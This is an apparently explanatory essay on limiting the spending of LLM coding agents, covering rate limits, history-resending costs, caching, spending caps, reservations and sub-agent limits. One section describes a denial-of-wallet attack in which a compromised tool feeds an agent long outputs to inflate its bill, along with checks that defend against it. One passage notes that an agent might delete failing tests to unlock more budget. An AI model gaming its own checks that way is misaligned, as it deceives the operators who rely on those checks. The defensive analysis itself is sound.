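By step 50, each of the dependency agent's calls costs $0.43. At that price, the agent and its sub-agents would spend about $1,560 in an hour if they made all 3,620 calls the rate limit permits. This estimate is high, because earlier calls are cheaper and the agents would have to keep about ten calls in progress throughout. But the rate limit would allow that spending, and the second hour would cost almost as much as the first.

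More generally, the most that agents can spend in time *T* is (*b* + *rT*) times the cost of a call. If someone takes half an hour to respond to an alert, the bill could reach about $780. To keep the loss to about $60 over that half hour, the operator has to limit the rate to one request every 15 seconds, since (20 + 1,800/15) × $0.43 ≈ $60.

This extra time helps even where a spending cap exists, because caps can take effect late. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* reports that Google's caps have a delay of about ten minutes and that customers are liable for what they spend during it. That could be about $267 at one request a second, or about $26 at one every 15 seconds.

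Rate limits help much less when a few requests can do the damage. Silverlock warns that an agent with a database connection and internet access can read a table and send it elsewhere before controls tuned to human speed react. This takes only two requests, which the dependency agent's 20-credit bucket would allow.

### Legitimate bursts

A limit tight enough to contain a runaway agent also slows useful work. If the 13 agents in the dependency agent's tree together need 200 calls of ten seconds each, they can finish in about two and a half minutes without a limit. With a limit of one request every 15 seconds and bursts of up to 20, they need 45 minutes.

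A larger bucket of 100 credits cuts the same job to 25 minutes. It lets a runaway agent make at most 80 more calls over any period, costing about $34, because the bucket size *b* is added to the bound only once. Desgats agrees that legitimate traffic needs room for bursts but notes that the average rate and the burst size are not always easy to tune. The operator can start tuning them from the logs of normal runs.

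Fastly's *Cap what your team spends on AI with AI Runtime Control*, a tutorial for a commercial gateway, recommends setting the limit above anything normal work produces. Its example allows each engineer 500 requests a minute, to catch cases such as an agent that starts sub-agents across a large codebase. A limit this high doesn't delay legitimate bursts, but it allows much larger losses before anyone responds. The approach therefore depends on a separate spending cap, which the tutorial also sets.

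Delays matter more for some agents than for others. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (2026) recommends rate limits for callers that can slow down without affecting the outcome. The dependency agent works at night, so it can finish at three instead of two without inconveniencing anyone. Delays in the support agent keep customers waiting, so it should have a looser rate limit and rely more on its spending cap.

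The operator can also limit only the requests that keep failing instead of slowing everything. Frank reports that nearly half of all attempts to get certificates from Let's Encrypt came from clients that kept trying and almost never succeeded. The service began counting consecutive failures for each pair of account and domain and pausing the pairs that kept failing. This considerably reduced the load without disrupting other users. A gateway could similarly pause an agent after ten identical failed tool calls.

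That check would miss an agent whose calls all succeed but achieve nothing. A single agent looping at six calls a minute from Friday evening to Monday morning makes 22,680 calls in 63 hours. At $0.43 each, those calls cost about $9,750.

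## How an agent's bill grows

The dependency agent's first model call costs 4 cents and its fiftieth costs 43 cents, even if each only reads one file, because the surrounding program resends the whole history at every step.

### The cost of resending the history

Let the first prompt contain *P* model tokens, and let each step add *T*, which covers the model's reply and the tool's output. Step 1 sends *P*, step 2 sends *P* + *T*, and step *k* sends *P* + (*k* − 1)*T*. Over *N* steps, the agent sends the first prompt *N* times and sends 0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*N* − 1) additions. That sum is *N*(*N* − 1)/2, so the total input is:

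*N*·*P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 · *T*

For the dependency agent, *P* is 10,000, *T* is 2,000 and a million model tokens of input cost $4.

| Steps | Input from the first prompt | Input from the added history | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 90,000 | $0.76 |
| 25 | 250,000 | 600,000 | $3.40 |
| 50 | 500,000 | 2,450,000 | $11.80 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 9,900,000 | $43.60 |

The part of the bill from the first prompt grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the part from the history grows with the square of that number. The two are equal at 11 steps, and after that the history costs more. Going from 50 steps to 100 multiplies the total cost by 3.7. Without the 50-step limit, the agent would reach its $20 cap at step 67.

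A long tool result also costs more the earlier it arrives. If the agent reads a test log of 20,000 model tokens in step 5, it sends that log again in each of the 45 remaining steps, which costs $3.60. If it reads the log in step 45 instead, resending it costs 40 cents. Splitting a task can save money for the same reason. Two runs of 25 steps cost $6.80 together, $5 less than one run of 50, if the second run doesn't have to reread much of what the first one read.

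Real steps vary in size, but the totals are realistic for coding agents. *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction* (2025) reports that an agent uses about a million tokens per software issue, and attributes this to resending.

### What caching saves

Providers offer a discount on repeated input through prompt caching. The provider can store the intermediate values that the model computes for each token of a prompt, then reuse them if the next prompt starts with exactly the same text. An agent that only adds to the end of its history meets this condition at every step, so only the latest addition is new. According to *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues, 2026), cached input costs between 5% and 50% of the normal price, depending on the provider.

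Suppose the dependency agent's provider charges 10% of the full price for cached tokens. In a run of 50 steps, the agent pays the full price for its first prompt and 49 additions, which is 108,000 model tokens or 43 cents. The other 2,842,000 are cached and cost $1.14, so the run costs $1.57 instead of $11.80. A run of 100 steps costs $5.11 instead of $43.60. Doubling the number of steps still more than triples the bill, because caching reduces the price of the quadratic part to a tenth but doesn't remove it.

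Kumar (2026), in *TurnCost*, found a similar discount by simulating a cache for 600 published runs of coding agents. The cache would have supplied 98.6% of the input, and a cost estimate that left out caching was too high by a factor of 7.1 on average. These figures assume a nearly perfect cache. At 90% efficiency the factor falls to 4.0, and at 50% to 1.45.

Real caches work less well, partly because providers delete stored values after a while and may send a request to a machine that doesn't have them. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) reports that caching cut costs by 41% to 80% over 500 agent sessions with three providers. If the shop's test suite runs so long that the cache expires, the dependency agent's fiftieth call costs 43 cents instead of 5. An operator who plans for $1.57 could get a bill several times as high for the same 50 steps.

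### Shortening the history

The surrounding program can also delete or summarise old material. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) points out that if every prompt is kept to at most *W* model tokens, *N* steps send at most *N*·*W*, so the total grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. Without caching, a limit of 30,000 tokens per prompt would cut the cost of the dependency agent's 100 steps from $43.60 to $11.56. In *Green SARC*'s (2026) benchmark, limiting what each step passed on cut the cost of a 40-step loop by a factor of 4.7.

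But deletion interferes with caching. When the program removes something from the middle of the history, the new prompt matches the old one only up to that point, and the provider charges the full price for everything after it. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues measured the effect in 9,400 runs on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They tried 21 ways of deleting reasoning or tool output once it was two steps old, each with two coding agents. Deletion lowered the estimated cost in 26 of the 42 combinations without a caching discount, and in none of them with the discount. Deleting all the older tool output from one agent's history, for example, made its runs 29% cheaper without the discount and 20% more expensive with it.

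Agents also reread files to recover information they had lost. In the worst case, the share of file reads that repeated an earlier read rose to 7.5 times its usual level. The agents still solved about as many tasks in most combinations, so an operator who looked only at the success rate would have missed the extra work.

These experiments deleted material continually, which kept breaking the cache. Compressing the history once can still save money. Suppose the dependency agent replaces its history after step 50 of a 100-step run with a summary of 10,000 model tokens. It pays full price for the shortened prompt once and then benefits from the cache again. The run costs about $3.37, plus about 25 cents for writing the summary if output costs five times as much as input, compared with $5.11 without compression. The saving would disappear only if the agent needed more than 20 extra steps to look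 up what the summary left out.

Avoiding unnecessary steps may save more than shortening their output. In Kumar's data, the number of steps alone accounted for 84% of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale), while the average size of a tool result accounted for 4%. The most expensive runs had the most steps and relatively small tool results. Part of this relationship is automatic, because a run's cost is the sum of the costs of its steps. Nobody has shown that agents can skip steps and still solve the same tasks. The data also exclude runs that hit their step limit, which worry operators most.

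### A catalogue of overruns

The best public evidence on runaway agents is the catalogue in Sajjad Khan's *Token Budgets*. Khan selected 21 agent projects on GitHub, a site where developers publish code and report faults. Each project had at least 1,000 stars from users and either offered a budget setting or had a report of runaway costs. Khan searched the projects' fault reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway", and found 167 candidates. Khan kept any report that gave a loss in dollars or model tokens, described how the failure happened, or showed that a maintainer had acknowledged the problem.

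Of the 110 remaining reports, 63 describe confirmed overruns. In another 28, a maintainer acknowledges that the software lacks a working budget control. A further 14 are requests for such a control, and 5 are borderline cases. One user lost about $2,150, the largest loss in the reports. Another lost $235 in four days to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because the function that compresses its history got stuck in a loop.

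Khan sorted all 110 reports by cause, including those that weren't confirmed overruns. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 reports from 12 projects or frameworks. In a loop that resends its history, each failed attempt also makes the next one more expensive. In 22 reports, the main problem was that people couldn't properly see what their agents were spending. Another 13 concern histories that grew too large. In one of these, a component for tracking the agent's work sent up to 2 million model tokens in a single call, which would cost $8 at the dependency agent's price.

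Missing budget controls account for 12 reports and delegation to several sub-agents for 11. Sub-agents working at the same time can overspend a shared budget because each may check the balance before the others have recorded their spending. The remaining 25 reports fall into three groups, one of which covers images. A single image, encoded as text, was 31 times as long as one model's maximum prompt.

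A second person coded the reports without seeing the original codes. Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.837 for the type of report, which is very good, but only 0.44 for the cause. The raters agreed well on poor cost visibility and much less on most other causes, so the count of 27 retry loops could change noticeably if someone else sorted the reports. The count of 63 is also less reliable than a reader would expect from a kappa of 0.837, because the raters used a slightly different set of types, such as "fixed bug" and "unfixed bug".

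The catalogue shows that overruns recur in independently developed software, but it can't show how common they are, because Khan searched for projects and reports that mentioned cost problems and didn't count the runs that went well. It also leaves out closed products and losses that users never reported in public. As a check, Khan examined 20 popular agent projects chosen without cost-related search terms and found similar reports in 12. That makes it less likely that the problem is peculiar to the original 21 projects, but only one person coded this sample, and it doesn't show what share of runs go over budget.

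### Denial of wallet

These overruns happened without an attacker. An attack that aims to run up the victim's bill is called denial of wallet, and Kelly, Glavin and Barrett described it in 2021 for cloud services that charge by use. Forcepoint, which sells security products, warns in TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* that security teams rarely watch billing dashboards, so such an attack might also go unnoticed for some time.

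*Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that raises an agent's bill. The attacker controls a tool that the agent already uses, such as a remote search service. The tool returns a plausible but needlessly long answer that gives the agent a reason to continue. The surrounding program stores the answer in the history, and the victim pays for it again at every later step. The attacker doesn't need the victim's credentials or access to the victim's machines. The agent may stay on task throughout, so a defence that looks for changed goals or stolen data can miss the attack.

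The attacker increases *T* in the formula and tries to increase *N*. If a compromised tool doubled what each step adds to the dependency agent's history, from 2,000 to 4,000 model tokens, a run of 50 steps would cost $21.60 without caching. The $20 cap would then stop the agent after step 48. A cap limits the financial loss, but the attacker can still use it to prevent the agent from completing its task.

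Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions, most of them attacks, on six families of models. In the most extreme session, the total input was 14,293 times the input of the first call. That ratio is so high partly because the sessions began with a request of only 2 to 10 model tokens, which makes any long session look large by comparison. Ordinary sessions also reached typical ratios of up to 55, depending on the model. The dependency agent would reach 295 in a normal run of 50 steps.

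Dollar amounts are a fairer comparison. Among the sessions the researchers could price, the most expensive attack cost $3.40 and the most expensive ordinary session cost 2.5 cents. Results varied widely between models. The simplest attack achieved little on Llama 3.3 70B because the model always stopped within two turns. But the same model ran longer under other versions of the attack, so an operator can't rely on it to stop early.

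In a separate experiment, the surrounding program either kept old tool results whole, deleted them or replaced them with short summaries produced by ordinary code rather than a model. On tasks where later results repeated the important facts, keeping everything cost 21.2% to 35.9% more than the alternatives, even after caching discounts. On tasks that depended on earlier results, the agents succeeded in 2 of 12 cases after deletion, compared with 10 or 11 of 12 with summaries.

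The saving of 21.2% to 35.9% came from tasks designed so that agents could do without the deleted material. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues found that deletion never saved money once caching was taken into account, but their coding agents often needed the deleted material and spent further steps finding it again.

### Checks before the next model call

Zhang and colleagues propose four limits, which the surrounding program checks before it sends a tool result to the model. They tested strict, moderate and relaxed versions. These are the moderate ones:

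| What the program limits | Moderate setting |
|---|---|
| Size of the input | 20,000 model tokens per turn and 50,000 per session |
| Growth of the prompt from one call to the next | 10,000 model tokens, or three times the first prompt if growth also exceeds 2,000 |
| Repeated tool use | 5 turns with tool calls in a row, 3 calls per turn, 15 calls in all |
| Cost | $0.10 per session |

These limits suit short sessions. The dependency agent would exceed the 10-cent limit in its third step, so its operator would need to set them much higher. The researchers advise operators to choose their own values.

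A test of the limits replayed records of 41 multi-turn attacks with each of the three versions, and the limits stopped all 123 replays. The check on growth triggered most of the stops, usually on the second turn. It raised only 2 false alarms in 1,050 ordinary sessions.

A replay can show when a limit would have stopped a recorded attack, but the record doesn't change in response. If a limit cut off a real attacker's tool calls, the attacker could try again with smaller answers or spread them over more sessions. The model might also behave differently if the program shortened a result instead of ending the session, and then the rest of the record would no longer apply. A replay of attacks also can't show whether legitimate tasks still succeed under the same limits. The researchers constructed six records of attacks that try to stay below the growth limit, and other limits caught them, but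 these were fixed sequences too.

The checks stopped 23 of 25 live attacks before the next model call, and a provider's limit on message size stopped the other two. In a separate live test, the checks blocked all 10 attacks and let all 20 ordinary tasks finish, though those tasks had only four steps. The researchers haven't released their code or data because they fear misuse, so others can't easily repeat the tests.

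### A cap that rises with progress

The fixed limits worked poorly on longer tasks. The moderate limit on consecutive tool turns interrupted all 60 ordinary tasks of 8 to 12 steps at the sixth turn. A revised rule based on both the number of turns and the growth of the history interrupted none of them, but the 10-cent cap still stopped seven.

Zhang and colleagues therefore tried a cap that rises when the agent makes progress. Each task had ten milestones, which a program outside the model checked. Claims of progress by the model or a tool didn't count. The agent could spend up to 10 cents at first, 13 cents after seven milestones, and 16 cents after all ten. On 24 tasks with Mistral Small 4, agents succeeded in 22 with the rising cap and 13 with a fixed cap of 10 cents, which had cut off nine tasks before they were complete. The average cost was 9.9 cents with the fixed cap and 11.3 cents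 with the rising cap.

Caching explains part of the difference. Each task ran once under each cap, and the second run could reuse input the first had left in the cache. With the fixed cap, agents succeeded in 4 of 12 tasks when they went first and 9 of 12 when they went second. With the rising cap, they succeeded in 11 of 12 either way. The experiment also didn't test a fixed cap of 16 cents, which might have let just as many tasks finish. The advantage of the rising cap should be that a stuck agent never gets the extra money, but the experiment included no stuck agents or attacks to test this.

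The web shop could use the same idea by giving the dependency agent $12 at first and the full $20 once half the packages are up to date and pass their tests. The program that checks this would need its own copy of the tests, because the agent edits the shop's code and might otherwise be able to get the rest of the budget by deleting the tests that fail.

Few tool developers seem to have built in limits like these. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public repositories of software for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Only 71, or 1.9%, contained visible code for any of the four kinds of limit, and none contained all four. Manual checks of a small sample found no errors in the clear cases. The scan covered tool servers and the software that carries their messages, but the researchers argue that these limits belong in the program that runs the agent.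 Operators may well enforce them there or in a gateway, so the scan gives little indication of how many agents run without limits.

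## Enforcing a spending cap

An ordinary run of the dependency agent costs $11.80 and ends at its 50-step limit, before reaching the $20 cap. Without the step limit, 66 steps would cost $19.80. The next call would cost 57 cents and bring the total to $20.37, so the gateway should refuse it and end the run. To do this, the gateway must calculate what a call could cost before sending it. This is difficult because the length of the model's reply isn't known yet, and sub-agents may be spending from the same budget at the same time.

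### Reserving the cost of a call

The gateway can deal with both problems by reserving money, much as a hotel holds a deposit on a guest's card and settles the bill at checkout. For each call, it does the following:

1. It works out the most that the call can cost.
2. In one indivisible operation, it compares this amount with the money left in the budget and, if there is enough, deducts it.
3. It sends the call, with a maximum output length set.
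4. When the reply arrives, it calculates the actual cost from the usage that the provider reports.
5. It returns the rest of the reservation to the budget.

If there isn't enough money, the gateway refuses the call and sends nothing. The amount to reserve is:

reservation = input price × input length + output price × maximum output length

Suppose output costs $20 per million model tokens and the operator allows up to 4,000 per reply. The dependency agent's fiftieth call contains 108,000 model tokens of input, so the gateway reserves 43 cents for input and 8 cents for output. If the reply uses only 500 model tokens, it costs 1 cent and the gateway returns the other 7 cents.

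Khan proves in *Token Budgets* that this procedure keeps spending within the cap, provided that the estimate of the input is high enough and the provider respects the maximum output length, reports usage truthfully and doesn't change its prices during the session. The proof is simple. If no call costs more than its reservation and the reservations never add up to more than the budget, the calls can't cost more than the budget either.

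The dependency agent's calls count against the budgets of the run, the identity, the project and the organisation, so the gateway has to make all four deductions or none. Otherwise it might deduct money from the run's budget when the project has none left. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs agents, similarly applies each charge to the program that incurs it and to every program above it.

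If the gateway can confirm that a call was never sent, it can return the whole reservation. If the connection drops after the call is sent, the provider may have done the work and billed for it, so *Agent libOS* charges the full reservation unless it has a better measurement. It also stores reservations permanently so that a crash doesn't erase them. The agent may lose some budget it never used, but its spending stays within the cap.

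### Checking after the call

Many tools use the simpler method of adding up costs as replies arrive and refusing further calls once the total reaches the cap. The total can still exceed the cap by the cost of calls the tool has admitted but not yet counted.

Let the cap be *B*, and suppose at most *c* calls are in progress at once, each costing at most *m*. When the tool admits its last call, the recorded total is still below *B*. At most *c* calls, including the new one, are missing from that total. Spending can therefore reach almost:

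*B* + *c*·*m*

With its 50-step limit, no call by the dependency agent costs more than 43 cents. Under a $20 cap, a single agent could therefore spend up to $20.43, and the tree of 13 agents up to about $25.60. If the gateway allows only four calls at a time, the tree's maximum falls to $21.73. An operator who can accept this overshoot may not need reservations. Another option is to lower the cap to $14.40, which keeps the whole tree within $20.

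The number *c* must include finished calls whose costs haven't reached the counter. If the tool relies on billing data that is ten minutes old, *c* includes every call from those ten minutes. For the dependency agent, those calls could cost $267, as calculated earlier, which is more than 13 times its cap for a run.

The surrounding program also has to check the budget at the right points. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) notes that a program that checks only after the model's replies can overspend while tools are running. The program can check again after each tool runs, and it can check each key's budget as well as the run's. The same work recommends testing a cap with a scripted stand-in for the provider, which returns prepared replies at known prices. The program should stop the run at the cap or just after it and report the reason.

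### Khan's comparison of existing tools

Khan tested both methods on an agent that kept retrying a failing task, with a spending cap of 2 cents. Each of the five existing mechanisms exceeded the cap in all 30 of its runs. Khan's own reservation system never exceeded it in 30 runs.

Three of the five mechanisms are step or turn counters in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, which are frameworks for building agents. These counters were never meant to limit costs, but Khan included them because developers use them as if they were spending caps. The other two mechanisms are a budget check that Khan wrote in the style of a tool called AgentGuard, and LiteLLM, a gateway that developers can install in front of several model providers. Both track dollars, but they check after each call and so let one call too many through, as the bound predicts for *c* = 1.

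In a related test, with a cap of about half a cent and ten runs for each combination, the counters performed much worse on some models than on others. With CrewAI limited to five iterations, the agent spent an average of 80% of the cap with GPT-4o mini and 1,395% with Claude Haiku 4.5. An operator therefore can't convert a step limit into dollars without knowing how much the model reads and writes at each step. LiteLLM's totals ranged from 105% to 168%. These percentages are high partly because the cap was so small that one extra call could use more than half of it. For the dependency agent, one extra call would cost about 2% of $20.

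Reservation also stayed below the cap in this test, but with Claude Haiku 4.5 it refused the first call because the estimate exceeded the cap, so the agent did no work. A simplified version with a cruder estimate spent 168% and 153% of the cap with two of the three providers. Reserving money therefore helps only if the estimate is high enough to cover the call and low enough to let the agent work.

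Khan ran the 30 repeats at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so they were nearly identical. As Khan acknowledges, each set of 30 amounts to little more than one observation. A further 160 runs, on two models at four temperatures, are stronger evidence. In those runs, reservation never exceeded the cap or refused a call it should have allowed.

### Three sub-agents and one counter

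Sub-agents that share a budget can overspend it even when each checks the balance first. Khan reproduced this with three sub-agents working at the same time on a budget of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units, and the program estimated it at 31.

In the version without a lock, each sub-agent read the balance, made its call and then recorded the cost. All three read a balance of 60 before any of them recorded a cost, so all three made their calls and together spent 69 units. This happened in all 30 trials. In the version with a lock, only one sub-agent at a time could check the balance and reserve money. The first reserved 31 units, which left 29, so the program refused the other two. This version stayed within the budget in all 30 trials. These trials also ran at temperature zero, so they demonstrate how the fault works but don't measure how often it occurs.

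When Khan varied the budget, the unlocked counter overspent only if three calls together cost more than the budget. With a budget of 69 units or more, it would have passed every test, so a developer might not discover the fault until someone lowers the cap or adds a fourth sub-agent.

With the lock, the program also allowed only one call, although two would have used just 46 of the 60 units. After the first reply arrived and the program returned 8 units, the budget held 37, enough to reserve another call. A gateway could let a call wait a few seconds for such refunds before refusing it.

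Khan's software uses Rust, a programming language whose compiler rejects code that tries to spend the same budget twice. The lock gives the same protection as long as every developer remembers to use it. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter using the same estimate worked as well.

### The cost of a cautious estimate

Khan's default reservations were typically four to six times the actual cost. The estimate counts every byte as a token, although a token usually covers several bytes, and assumes that every reply reaches its maximum length. For Anthropic's models, it also doubles the input estimate, because an undoubled estimate was once too low by a factor of 1.88.

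For one agent working alone, the loss is small. If the gateway reserved five times the cost of each call, the dependency agent without a step limit would stop after step 62 instead of step 66, with $2.39 unspent. Agents working in parallel lose more, because their reservations tie up money at the same time. A call that costs 43 cents would need a reservation of $2.16, so a full $20 budget would cover only nine such calls at once, too few for the tree's 13 agents. In a live test with the agent framework Rig and a cap of 5 cents, Khan's system completed 22 of 40 tasks, refused the rest and left about a cent unspent.

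The gateway can get a nearly exact figure by asking the provider to count the input first. This brought Khan's reservations down to between 1.0 and 1.1 times the actual cost, but added about one to two seconds to each call. This delay is tolerable for a nightly agent whose calls already take ten seconds.

When an agent resends its history, the gateway can also use the token usage reported for the last call to estimate the next call's input. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes programs that correct their estimates this way. By step 50, the gateway already has an exact count for 106,000 of the dependency agent's 108,000 input tokens. Even if it estimated the 2,000 new tokens at five times their actual number, the input estimate would be only 7% too high.

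Caching also makes reservations less accurate. The provider may no longer have the history in its cache, so the gateway has to reserve the full price and usually returns most of it afterwards.

### Costs that escape the estimate

Some models produce hidden reasoning before they answer, and providers bill for it as output. According to Khan, the maximum output length doesn't limit this reasoning, which can be 5 to 50 times as long as the visible answer. A 500-token reply could therefore involve up to 25,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, costing 50 cents, while the gateway in the earlier example reserved only 8 cents for output. Khan recommends limiting reasoning with the provider's setting and adding that amount to the reservation. Operators should check whether each model's maximum output length includes reasoning, since the problem doesn't arise if it does.

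The gateway also depends on the provider's usage reports. In a simulation of a provider that reported only half of the true usage, Khan found that 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded their cap. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session exceeded its cap, by an average of 138%. Comparing the records with the actual bill after every three calls reduced the average excess to 23%, but this assumes the bill is always up to date. Smaller errors happen in practice. For example, if a program cancels a reply halfway through, the message with the final usage may never arrive. The gateway should then keep the whole reservation.

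Calls made in the background to check an agent's work or manage its memory aren't included in any task's cost, which *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* lists as an unsolved problem. For example, a call that summarises the dependency agent's history should count towards the $20. All such calls do at least pass through a gateway. The gateway also needs a price for each model, because it could otherwise treat a new model without a listed price as free.

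### What the providers enforce

OpenAI offers both caps and alerts. According to its *Spend limits*, a customer can set a monthly limit for the whole organisation or for one project, but must switch on enforcement before OpenAI will refuse requests. OpenAI warns that enforcement isn't immediate, so spending can go slightly over the limit.

OpenAI's project limits have not always worked this way. Willison (2024) welcomed them in May 2024, when OpenAI stated on its settings page that it would reject requests above the limit. In a later discussion on OpenAI's forum, *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a user quoted a description under which requests would continue past the limit. In another, *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, a user reported that a project had spent $1,800 against a cap of $1,000, and others disagreed about whether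 hard limits had recently worked at all. These complaints are unverified, but they are a good reason to test a cap. An operator can set a one-dollar limit on a spare project and check whether calls stop when spending reaches it.

Anthropic caps monthly spending at $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on the customer's tier, and refuses requests above that. Customers can set lower limits for the organisation and for each workspace. But a limit on the default workspace might not count or stop usage by Managed Agents, which Anthropic hosts for its customers. The organisation's limit does cover them. Mistral's *Usage limits* describes a similar monthly cap for each workspace, and the company rejects requests once the cap is reached.

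Google's caps for its Gemini models have the ten-minute delay described earlier, although its separate limits on spending in any ten-minute period can reduce the loss. Khan cites documentation of AWS budgets that can withdraw an account's access to the company's model service when spending crosses a threshold, but didn't test them. An operator who relies on such a budget needs to know how out of date its billing data can be.

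The monthly limits also don't suit an agent with a daily budget. At $60 a day, the dependency agent needs about $1,800 a month. If it has its own project with that limit, a runaway tree of agents making calls at the highest permitted rate could spend all of it in about 70 minutes on the first day. The provider would then block the agent until the next month, unless the operator raised the limit. The provider's cap still protects the company from a much larger loss, but the operator has to enforce the daily and per-run caps elsewhere.

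### Budgets at a gateway

Commercial gateways offer more specific spending caps. In June, Cloudflare (2026) announced limits by model, provider and customer-defined attributes such as user, team or application.

| Service | What the budget covers | Period | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Organisation or project | Month | Refuses calls, if the customer has switched on enforcement |
| Anthropic | Organisation or workspace | Month | Refuses calls |
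| Mistral | Workspace | Month | Refuses calls |
| Cloudflare's gateway | Model, provider, user, team or application | Day, week or month | Refuses calls or switches to another model |
| Fastly's gateway | Key | Month | Sends an alert, or sends an alert and refuses calls |

The gateway uses a call's attributes to determine which budget to charge, but Cloudflare explains that it accepts whatever attributes an application sends without verifying them. If the dependency agent's program labelled its calls "customer support", they would draw on the support team's budget instead of its own. Cloudflare therefore also began testing budgets tied to verified identities, including a named identity for each agent.

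A daily budget that resets at midnight has the same weakness as a fixed window for requests. Because the dependency agent works at night, it could spend two days' budget, $120, in quick succession. Cloudflare also offers rolling periods, which avoid this problem.

Switching to a cheaper model at the limit lets people continue working, but an agent stuck in a loop will also continue, at the lower price. Total spending therefore remains unlimited unless the cheaper model has its own cap. The operator should also test the agent with the cheaper model, which may be more vulnerable to prompt injection.

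Companies can also run a gateway themselves. Anthropic's documentation for its self-hosted gateway includes an example in which every developer may spend up to $500 a month and contractors may spend no more than $100 a day. The daily limit prevents a contractor's agent from using up the month's budget in one night.

### Hard caps, alerts and extensions

An alert limits spending only if someone reads it and acts in time. Suppose the dependency agent has no step limit and the operator receives an alert at $15. The agent passes that amount in step 57 and reaches its cap nine steps later. If each call takes ten seconds, the operator has about a minute and a half to respond, probably in the middle of the night. If sub-agents are working in parallel, the operator has even less time.

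Alerts are more useful for budgets that people spend slowly. In Fastly's tutorial, the gateway sends an alert when a developer's monthly spending reaches $300 and blocks the developer's key at $400. Someone who spends $400 evenly over a month has about a week between the alert and the block, which is enough time to find out why costs are high or to ask for more money.

The argument against hard caps is that they interrupt useful work. OpenAI warns that its hard limits can stop production traffic, so a busy day for the web shop could leave customers without a support agent. A cap can also waste money already spent. If the dependency agent stops at $19.80 halfway through an update, the shop may have paid for a broken branch of its code. A fixed 10-cent cap caused the same problem in the earlier experiment, where it cut off nine unfinished tasks.

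Companies have recently begun to set such limits for their employees, many of whom use coding agents. In *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending* (Bloomberg, November 2026), Gurman writes that Apple cut the daily cap for some engineers from $300 to $200 in October and was considering $100 for some teams. Many groups outside engineering had a cap of $100, which could fall to $25. Employees who need more can ask senior leaders for an exemption. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Apple declined to comment.

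Even the reduced cap of $200 would pay for ten full runs of the dependency agent every day. Some of Gurman's sources said few employees had used their full $300, so the savings are unclear. A cap well above normal use can still be worthwhile, since it limits the cost of a runaway agent without disturbing anyone else.

Other companies have stricter limits. Tesla allows employees $200 a week, according to Gurman, and Uber allows $1,500 a month for each coding tool. ITPro's *Apple set to cap employee AI use amid rising costs* reports that Uber introduced its limit after spending its annual AI budget in four months. Gurman writes that Microsoft has tightened its allowances, but ITPro reports that it has no formal cap.

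Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping* compares several approaches taken by advertising agencies. Roast has limited each employee's use since March, and its head of innovation says the limit has stopped some people from using AI for repetitive tasks better suited to other software. PMG sets a limit of $50 a day, and employees who reach it more than once may get a larger budget or advice on choosing a different model. At Brainlabs, employees who reach their limit show their work to their department head, who moves them to a higher tier if the work is good.

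Domino Data Lab, a software company, gives each employee a budget based on the value it expects from that person's use of AI. According to IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*, employees can approve some of their own spending through a separate procedure. That may work for people, who have to justify their decisions to colleagues. An agent that could approve its own extra spending would have no cap, so the approval has to come from outside the agent.

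None of these companies has published a comparison of employees' work before and after the limits, so the claims about better habits are based on managers' impressions. The companies also set most of these limits for people, who notice when they aren't making progress and can explain why they need more, whereas an agent running overnight may do neither. Ramp, which makes expense management software, treats overnight work separately by forbidding the most advanced models for certain tasks that run on a loop, such as compiling a daily news briefing.

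For the dependency agent, the operator could combine a hard cap with an earlier warning to the surrounding program. At $18, the program would stop giving the agent new packages to update and tell it to finish or undo the current one. The remaining $2 would pay for at least three more calls, even at the 57 cents a call costs by step 67. If the agent did not follow the instruction, the program could restore the last version that passed its tests, which requires no model call.

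## Bounding steps, recursion depth and the number of sub-agents

The program around the model can count steps and sub-agents exactly, but a gateway has to estimate what a call will cost. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), a formal scheme for limiting what agents consume, therefore classes iteration limits as fully enforceable and cost ceilings as only approximately enforceable. Counts also help an operator find a fault, because reaching the depth limit points to a problem with delegation, while spending $20 could have many causes.

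### Steps, depth, fan-out and totals

Operators can easily confuse four limits, partly because some frameworks use the word "recursion" for ordinary steps.

| Limit | What it counts | Dependency agent | What it doesn't restrict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Turns of one agent's loop | 50 | The number of agents |
| Recursion depth | Delegations between the first agent and a sub-agent | 2 | The number of agents at each depth |
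| Fan-out | Sub-agents that one agent starts | 3 | The length of a chain of delegations |
| Total agents | All agents in the run | No separate limit | The work each agent does |

The dependency agent has no separate limit on the total, but depth and fan-out together imply one. If every agent starts *k* sub-agents, there are *k* agents at depth 1, *k*² at depth 2, and so on down to *kᵈ* at depth *d*. Including the first agent, the total is:

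1 + *k* + *k*² + … + *kᵈ*

For *k* greater than 1, this equals (*k*ᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/(*k* − 1). The next table applies the formula to a fan-out of 3, assuming that every agent uses all 50 of its steps, at $11.80 each, and that no spending cap applies.

| Maximum depth | Agents | Steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 | $11.80 |
| 1 | 4 | 200 | $47.20 |
| 2 | 13 | 650 | $153.40 |
| 3 | 40 | 2,000 | $472.00 |
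| 5 | 364 | 18,200 | $4,295.20 |

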